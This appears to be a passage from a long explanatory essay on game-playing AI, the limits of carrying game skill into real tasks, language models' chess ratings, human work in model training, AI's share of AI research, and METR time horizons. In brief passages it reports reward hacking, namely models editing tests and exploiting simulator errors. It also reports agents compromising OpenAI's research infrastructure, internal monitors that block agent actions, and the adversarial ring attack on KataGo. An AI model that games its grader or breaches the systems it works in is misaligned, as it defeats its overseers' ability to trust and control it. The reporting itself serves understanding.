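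Engines can also give contradictory scores. If neither side can castle any more, a chess position and its left-to-right mirror image are equivalent, so they should get the same score. A network that learned its weights from examples isn't guaranteed to score them the same. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), and reported cases in which a superhuman chess engine gave opposing scores to equivalent positions. Their method needs no stronger player to judge the engine, because when two equivalent positions get opposite scores, at least one score must be wrong.

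### How much can skill make up for?

A handicap measures how large a disadvantage a stronger player can overcome. In 2014, Stockfish could give Nakamura a pawn and the first move and still beat him overall. The vision transformer reached ninth place on the public Go server, where it mostly gave its human opponents one to six extra stones.

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders claimed that a grandmaster should crush AlphaZero if AlphaZero started without its queen. Nobody outside DeepMind can test this on AlphaZero, but volunteers have since trained versions of Leela for odds games, including one that starts without a queen. That version has beaten grandmasters in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, so "crush" is too strong for fast chess. The claim may well be right when players have hours to think, because a grandmaster then makes far fewer mistakes.

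The time limit makes such a difference because a side that starts a queen down can win only if its opponent makes errors. Against perfect play, it would almost certainly lose however well it played. The largest handicap a program can give therefore depends as much on how error-prone its opponent is as on its own strength. Pelrine could likewise give KataGo nine stones and win because he knew an error that it would make again and again.

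### Humans have blind spots too

Grandmasters blunder too, and nobody has run the KataGo experiment on one. It would require a copy of the grandmaster that could play millions of games without tiring or learning, and give its first impression of any position on request. An attacker trained against that copy might well find a strange sequence of moves that beats the grandmaster almost every time. Images raise the same question. Altered pictures can fool a computer while looking normal to people, but researchers don't yet know how far people are immune to such changes.

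A blind spot does not by itself separate KataGo from people. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes a fairer test. It calls a system human-robust if a reasonably competent person could never take over a decision and, without hindsight, consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The test counts only failures that people would avoid, so it works even though people have flaws too. None of the defended Go programs passes, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could stop these attacks virtually every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring.

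People also learn from a defeat. A grandmaster who lost to the ring would look for it in the next game. The bot that Pelrine played lost to it in 14 of 15 games because its weights did not change after a loss. KataGo got better at handling rings only after Wu learned of the problem and changed the training.

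## Why does skill at a game not carry over to the world outside it?

KataGo and Stockfish could not run a shop, if only because neither can read a delivery note. But even a new network with suitable inputs and outputs, trained to run a shop using AlphaZero's method, would almost certainly fail, because the method depends on features of games that shops lack.

### What a chess program gets for nothing

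Researchers usually describe learning by trial and error as a Markov decision process. It has four parts:

- the states, which are the situations the learner can be in
- the actions open to the learner in each state
- the transitions P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- the reward R(s, a), a number for how good or bad the immediate result is

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the learner got there. The learner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

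E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Every chess game ends, so in chess γ can be 1.

Chess fits this description very well. A state is the position, plus whose turn it is and the few facts about earlier moves that the rules refer to, such as whether a king has moved. The actions are the legal moves. The rules determine exactly what each move does, and in self-play a copy of the program supplies the opponent's replies. The reward is 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. A shop also has states, actions and rewards, but the learner has much worse access to them.

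| What helps a learner | Chess | A shop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rules | A few pages that don't change | Nobody knows exactly how customers will react to a price, and their reactions change |
| A perfect simulator | The rules are enough to play out any line | Any simulated shop is partly guesswork |
| Free restarts | Set up the pieces again | Bankruptcy is final, and annoyed customers remember |
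| An unambiguous score | Win, draw or loss | Profit, but over what period, and at what cost to staff and reputation? |
| A full view | Everything is on the board | The owner can't see why someone left without buying, or what a rival is planning |

A shop cannot be restarted like a game, and that alone would rule out training the way AlphaZero did. If one day in the shop counts as one game, AlphaZero's 44 million practice games would take about 120,000 years. A chain of 10,000 shops could complete them in 12 years, but customers and prices would have changed long before then.

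Noise makes each of those days less informative. Suppose a shop takes £1,000 on an average day, with a standard deviation of £200, and a new window display would add £20. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the owner must try each display for about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (200/20)² ≈ 1,570 days

which comes to more than eight years for the pair. Stockfish's developers can settle such questions by playing more games.

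Success is also harder to score outside a game. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used chess largely because an engine can grade any move cheaply and repeatably, while open-ended work often needs expensive judges. The whole study cost around $800. A score that is easy to measure can also mislead. A shopkeeper who stops repairing the roof will show a better profit this year, and a program that learned only from this year's profit would learn to do the same.

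In a simulated shop, a program could restart as often as it can in a game. The simulation would also contain errors, and a program trained to maximize simulated profit will tend to find the errors that raise that profit. Simulation is still useful where people can model the world closely, but a shop depends on its customers, whom nobody can model closely.

Hidden information and chance matter less than some of the other features. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs have beaten top professionals at poker, even though the opponent's cards are hidden and the deck is shuffled. Poker still has exact rules, free restarts and a score in chips, so a program can learn it by playing enough hands. Luck mostly increases the number of games needed. On Game Arena, a platform where language models play each other, 40 games were enough to compare two models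 at chess, while poker took 20,000 hands. The organisers also dealt each set of cards twice with the seats swapped, which cancels much of the luck. A shopkeeper comparing two window displays can't do the same, because no day can be repeated with only the display changed.

### The method has moved, even if the skill has not

AlphaZero's training procedure can be used for different games, though each network it produces is tied to one. The procedure needs a way to try things and a reliable way to check the results, and some fields besides games have both. The clearest case is formal mathematics, where people write proofs in a programming language such as Lean and a computer checks every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems,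 a silver-medal score.

Mathematics is harder for a program to learn than chess, even with a perfect proof checker. In self-play the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so there are wins and losses to learn from at every level. A program that can't prove a theorem fails repeatedly, and somebody has to find it easier theorems. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that the best of six systems on ArxivLean, a formal-mathematics test, was Aristotle, which scored 17% in April 2026. Later systems may well have passed that, since scores in this field go out of date within months.

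A more recent experiment moved the method in the other direction, from mathematics and programming back to chess. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, started with Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba that played worse than a program choosing legal moves at random. They first trained it on chess discussions and on games from their own tournament. Then they used a technique that AI developers apply to mathematics and code. The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker gives each answer i a reward r(i), and the training makes the answer more or less likely according to

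A(i) = (r(i) − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Answers that are better than average have a positive A and become more likely. Stockfish checked the answers. The model's rating rose from 1335 to 1612 in the first stage and to 1776 in the second, compared with 1524 for the random player.

The chess training also improved the model's results on tests of programming, competition mathematics and logic puzzles, so some skill did carry over. But the model still played chess poorly unless the software gave it a list of legal moves, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be relying more on memory than on an understanding of strategy.

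### How well do general-purpose models play chess?

If chess skill and general ability were closely linked, the best language models should play chess very well. *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google's August 2025 announcement of Game Arena, describes games as a "robust signal" of models' "general problem-solving intelligence". It also acknowledges that Stockfish would beat every leading language model at chess.

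Even among games, being best at one is little evidence of skill at another. In Game Arena's chess, a model reads the position and the earlier moves as text and writes its next move. It gets no tools and no list of legal moves, and it loses if it fails to produce a legal move in four attempts. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared eleven models, all available by February 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of 1325, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 933 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. The scale gives the weakest model 0, so these ratings can't be compared with human ones. The order changed completely at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most and Gemini 3 Pro lost money overall, apparently in part because it folded too often.

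Liu and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, in over 800 chess games. None of them beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, and a few did worse than random play. The best, OpenAI's o3, solved 56% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 75% for Maia-1100 and 98% for Stockfish. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a test of more than 50 models, found that strong reasoning in other fields did not carry over to chess.

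Newer models have passed Maia-1100. The table shows part of chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* from November 2026. This hobby project calibrates its ratings to those on the chess website Lichess by including programs with known ratings there. The word in brackets shows how much reasoning the model's settings allowed before each move.

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
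|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| Maia-1900, imitating stronger amateurs | 1816 | fixed | 262 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 501 | 359–643 | 55 |
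| Random moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |

The best general-purpose models now seem to play chess like good club players, which is still far below Stockfish. Reasoning before each move helps a great deal. Gemini 3 Flash Preview is rated 328 on its minimal reasoning setting and 1866 on medium. But a model's general ability doesn't predict its chess rating. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which is three years old and far weaker than GPT-5.5 at almost everything else, is rated more than 1,100 points higher at chess.

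These ratings are uncertain, and not only because they are based on few games. A different project, ChessBench, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in July 2026 with a rating of just 1149, 30 points ahead of GPT-5.5, according to *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of its results by Anthropic's Claude. In the November table, the gap between the same two models is more than 1,600 points. Different zero points on the two scales would not change the gap, so the tests must differ in something that affects the models unequally, perhaps how the software shows them the board or how much reasoning it allows. The person who runs chessbenchllm also expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a repeated weakness, as Pelrine did with KataGo.

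The summary of ChessBench argues that language models play badly because they lose track of the board. Its main evidence is that a list of the legal moves raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. This is suggestive, but a model that still fails 27% of the time when given the list must also have some other problem, perhaps with the required format. Liu and colleagues found that o3 and other reasoning models could name a piece on a given square and list its moves almost perfectly. The newest models rarely attempt illegal moves. In the November table, GPT-6 Astra's first attempt is legal 99.5% of the time. If errors are independent, it still has about an 18% chance of at least one illegal attempt in a 40-move game, whereas a human player of similar strength would almost never make one.

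All of this concerns models playing unaided. A general-purpose model with access to a computer can install Stockfish, send it the position and copy its move, which takes a few lines of code. Together they would beat any human. In practice, this matters more than the ratings, because a model that can pick the right tool doesn't need the skill itself. But this works only where somebody has already built the tool, and nobody has built a program that runs a shop as well as Stockfish plays chess.

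### Narayanan and Kapoor on games and the world

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that we can infer little about the rest of life from results like AlphaZero's. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its large effects to take decades. They distinguish AI methods, which benchmarks measure, from the applications people build with them and the adoption of those applications. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. They argue that this reveals "remarkably little" about whether it can practise law, because the exam overweights knowledge of the subject and underweights skills that are hard to test.

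Their point about games is that chess leaves an unusual amount of room above the best humans. There is no luck in it, so a program that calculates further keeps winning more. Narayanan and Kapoor think that few important tasks are like this. In forecasting political events, for example, chance limits everyone, and skilled people may already be close to the limit. A little algebra shows why that would matter. Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster says q. If the forecaster's penalty is the squared distance between q and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the expected penalty is

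p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster affects only part of the expected squared-error penalty. If an event has a 0.3 probability, a person who says 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.22. A perfect forecaster, who says 0.3, has an expected penalty of 0.21, which no amount of intelligence can reduce.

The argument's weak point is p, which depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has read the relevant documents, or noticed a pattern that others missed, may say 0.9 where everyone else says 0.3, and that person's floor is lower. Nobody knows how much of the uncertainty about an election is chance and how much is information that people haven't put together. The argument is more convincing for rare upheavals such as revolutions, because there are few past cases to learn from and the outcome may not be known for years. Prospect gives revolutions as an example of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect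 AI to stay bad at predicting.

Their other argument is that real-world feedback is slow. In slides for a talk, Narayanan writes that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to learn by doing. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades to develop. Developers can't put a bad self-driving system on the roads 44 million times, so each improvement has to wait for careful real-world use.

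Language models did not learn their broad skills by AlphaZero's method, and I think the best reply starts with that difference.

Language models started from a vast amount of text, much of it by people who had already dealt with the world's noise and slow feedback. A new shopkeeper doesn't need 120,000 years of practice, because she already knows what money is and why people dislike queues. A language model has been trained on text about both, and on advice from other shopkeepers. This training has already produced wide competence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, one model writes documents, builds spreadsheets and presentations, and creates and hosts websites. The praise for the quality of this work is the company's own, but anyone who uses such a model can see its range, which the history of chess engines gave no reason to expect.

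Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and still be right about games. If wide competence came from text, AlphaZero's victories were not evidence for it. The reply is a stronger objection to the idea that every new field needs its own slow round of learning by doing. Narayanan seems to treat this as an open question. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter reports that he said a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his view.

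When she debated him in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra proposed testing more directly how well training on games, simulations and other easily collected data transfers to messier tasks such as booking flights, and then to making money, surviving in the wild and avoiding being shut down. She said that good tests of this don't exist. The gains that Liu and colleagues found after chess training are a small piece of evidence for such transfer, but they were in programming, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a computer can check the answers, which it can't do when booking a flight for a family whose members disagree about dates.

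## What do people still do in building an AI model?

Developers who train a model on tasks that no program can check, such as booking the right flight for a divided family, need people to judge the results. These judgments make up much of the human work in building a general-purpose model. People also write training material, choose what to try next and decide whether to release the model. AI systems now write most of the code used in this work, at least at Anthropic, which publishes figures.

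### Text, examples and ratings

The first stage of training uses text that people wrote for other purposes, such as web pages, books and computer programs. Engineers choose the sources and build the filters that remove spam and duplicates. The supply of text is finite. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and they expected developers to be using all of it some time between 2026 and 2032 if models kept growing at the same pace.

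After this stage, a model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may add "What is the capital of Chile?", because quizzes on the web list one question after another. Developers therefore pay people to write example answers, then train the model to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in 2022. The training used example answers to some 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst for about 33,000 prompts.

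The rankings train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores until

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

fits the contractors' choices as well as possible. This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with answers in place of chess players, and one point of r is worth about 174 Elo points. If answer A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. The main model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In this way a few tens of thousands of human rankings can grade far more answers than the contractors ever read. Their habits get copied too. If they tended to prefer long answers, the model will learn to pad.

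A model can also do some of the rating. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compared two answers against a written list of principles and picked the less harmful one. People wrote the principles, and human raters still judged which answers were helpful.

### Practice tasks and the people who write them

Developers now also train models on many practice tasks with automatic graders, much as Liu and colleagues used Stockfish to grade chess moves. People have to write each task, set up a place to work on it (such as a copy of a company's software) and supply the grader. For a programming task, the grader can be a set of tests the program must pass. For a legal memo, an expert typically lists the points a good answer must contain, and another model marks the answers against the list. People also have to watch for cheating, since a model that can edit the tests may do that instead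 of fixing the program.

This has changed whom the industry hires. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general data annotators and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors. Together they earned over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That is roughly 17,600 paid hours a day, or 2,200 people working eight hours each, so most of the contractors must work very little or only occasionally. Headcounts like Mercor's also can't simply be added up across companies, because one person may be registered with several.

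### Can a model learn from its own output?

Hiring experts is expensive and human text is running short, so developers also train models on text that models produced. The simplest recipe is to let a model attempt a problem many times, throw away the attempts that a checker rejects, and train on the rest. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

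1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Training on the successful attempt makes the model more likely to succeed the first time. The model wrote everything it trained on, but the checker added the information about which attempts were right.

This works well in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a model called R1-Zero in this general way, with automatic checks and no example solutions written by people. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the version it released in January 2025, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand selected examples. Both versions started from a model trained on ordinary text.

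People don't necessarily have to write the problems either. In 2025 a team led from Tsinghua University built Absolute Zero, a system in which a language model invents programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, while a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model gets no reward for inventing a puzzle it never solves. For any other puzzle, the reward is 1 minus the model's success rate at solving it, so puzzles that are hard but possible get the highest reward. As in self-play, the problems get harder as the model improves. But the team chose programming as the subject, because a computer can check the answers.

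Without a check, training on generated text can make a model worse. Suppose a rare but correct phrase makes up a share q of the phrases in some text, and the next model learns only from a sample of n phrases that the last one produced. The chance that the sample misses the phrase altogether is

(1 − q)^n

which is 37% if q is one in a thousand and n is a thousand. In this simplified picture, a model that has never seen the phrase can't produce it, so every later generation lacks it too. Each round loses a few more rare things, and the output gets narrower.

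Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed the effect with a small language model in 2024. They trained each generation on the previous one's output, and after several rounds the model answered a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original text in every round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected the same year that developers don't throw their old data away. When they kept the human text and added each generation's output to it, the error stopped growing. For a simple linear model, they proved that the error stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error if the data accumulates, but grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last.

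The old human text is therefore probably enough to prevent a collapse, provided that developers keep it and can filter what they add. But it contains nothing about what happened after people wrote it, and a model can't generate the result of an experiment that nobody has run. So even a developer with unlimited generated text needs some new observations of the world.

### How much of the work does AI do?

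Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into production in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experiments. The share was lower outside AI laboratories, at least until recently. Fortune (2026) reported in January that a study in *Science* had found that AI wrote about 29% of US functions in the programming language Python on the code-sharing site GitHub.

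Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company acknowledges that lines of code are a poor measure of work and that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the newest model as without AI, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions rarely get well-calibrated answers.

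The work that people keep also limits the gain. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If 80% of the work goes ten times faster, the whole job goes only about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the job would go only five times faster. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. It now also has Claude review every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

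Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, by a broader measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The term "leads" comes from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists over sixty AI development tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. The shares in the table come from Raj's *AI is now building AI*, except those for levels 0–2 and 3, which were calculated by subtraction.

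| Level | Who does what | Share at Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | AI does nothing, or helps with parts of a task that a person drives | Under 10% |
| 3, "collaborates" | AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | Over 64% |
| 4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
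| 5, "autonomous" | AI does the task with little or no human involvement | None |

In ordinary speech, the person who leads a project usually has some say in what the project is. At level 4, someone other than the AI system makes the request and approves the result. At level 5, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, an AI system would find a problem, work out what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution by itself.

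The share at level 4 was under 1% in February. The rise since then doesn't require an equally sudden change in the model, because a modest improvement can move many tasks past the level 4 threshold at once. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Another company's model might well rate the same tasks differently, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

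OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. In September, the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the agents do little planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than the program that carries it out.

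OpenAI's agents also need a good deal of help along the way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* picks out the most telling number: of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one intervention. That leaves out the tasks that failed. By mid-August agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked, but running time is a generous measure of work. At Anthropic, agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

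### Choosing what to try next

AI systems do best at research when someone has already defined success. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make a small training program run faster without failing any checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

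A harder experiment gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The goal was to close the performance gap between the weak model working alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, and the computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

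Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments when its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If these were the only two kinds of moment in research, the model would do better than the researcher overall only if researchers went wrong more than about two-thirds of the time.

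In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test with no ready-made score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had just submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data that differs from its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the open web. It could not look up the answers because the papers weren't public. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

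The graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other 1 ("Strong Reject"). David Africa, who graded the first, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the second, the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, compared this to trying to prove a general claim by example.

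The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in three times, to patch a bug in the agent software, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' first ideas were good too, and resembled those the human authors had started with. But the agents responded poorly when an idea failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents had to consult AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human authors later identified. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, although they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.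 When the team repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent all its money in just over two days, but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor are on the team, which acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the scores were 1 and 2, so it would take a lot of bias to change the conclusion. The models' age is a more serious limitation, because developers have since released stronger ones. The team couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in this kind of research.

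Anthropic responds to results like these by arguing that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. It says most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research. If little of it does, agents with poor judgement could still speed up AI development a great deal.

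Training might also improve judgement, if AI reviewers could serve as graders. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and the human authors agreed with it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. Training on such a reviewer's grades would be useless, because every paper would get the same grade.

### Testing and approval

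Before a release, people decide what to test a model for, what result would be unacceptable and whether to go ahead. They increasingly leave monitoring to other models. Raj reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's busiest internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and only about 50 of those reached a person.

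People still decide when to stop. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service in which its models trained until it had added restrictions, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on that model further. In the following week researchers gave Astra-class models 59% less computing and shifted about 85% of the difference to other models.

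## How long can AI agents work before a person has to step in?

OpenAI's agents needed a person's help in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. Few companies publish counts like that. The best-known measure of what agents can do alone comes from METR, and it tracks how long a task they can finish rather than how often a person has to help.

### METR's time horizon

METR tests agents on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can mark. It also pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, and the average of their successful times (the geometric mean) becomes the task's length. The current suite has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). An agent attempts each task six times with nobody helping, and METR fits a curve to the results. In the form used by Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI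 agents*, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly ½, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%.

The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish one two-hour task in 20 minutes, or run all night on another without finishing it.

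| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from January, when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. In March it corrected a fitting error, lowering recent models' values by up to 20%, so the January values for 2025 models are probably a little high. The January values show the horizon doubling about every three months since 2024. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

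METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so they can't measure the upper limit of a model that solves most of the longest ones. In June METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but described them as not robust.

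The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, more than an hour less than on the new one. The people METR timed had never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project may need much less time. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of using automatic tests. It expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

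Running the test also requires people. The thousand or so runs for one model should take about a day, but the process typically takes one to two weeks, partly because staff have to restart broken infrastructure, repair tasks and check suspicious runs for cheating.

### Does an agent fail at a steady rate?

Someone who leaves an agent alone overnight usually wants better odds than 50%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to work them out. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human time, however far it has got. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

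P = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = T × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32T. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5's results don't fit a constant failure rate. It had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, according to the technology site The Decoder. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. By 2026 Ord had changed his mind, and Zhao quotes him as concluding that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on, which would make an agent that gets through the first hour less likely to fail in the second.

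But Zhao shows that METR's curve can't establish that either. Suppose that agents fail at a steady rate in every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours. Then 27% of all runs fail in the first hour, 20% of the survivors fail in the second, and 14% of the rest fail in the third. The overall failure rate falls only because the runs on hard tasks end early. METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

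Zhao proposes looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is steady, an agent is exactly as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as to complete a comparable two-hour task once. If the risk of failure rises during a task, the agent is more likely to complete the two short runs. For the five leading models in METR's original data, two successes were more common than a steady or falling rate would allow, which suggests that the risk rises. On the newer suite, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. The apparent rise could also occur because human time is only a loose guide to how difficult a task is for an AI. Separating the two explanations would require experiments with the same task at several lengths.

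Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when an agent repeated the same task, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the outcomes were independent. An agent that has failed a task is therefore likely to fail it again, so restarting it is a poor substitute for a person's help.

Nobody knows how long agents can work at very high reliability. If Opus 4.5 fails at a steady rate, its 99% horizon is about four minutes. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through the two measured points, gives about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

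### Why recovery matters more than the number of errors
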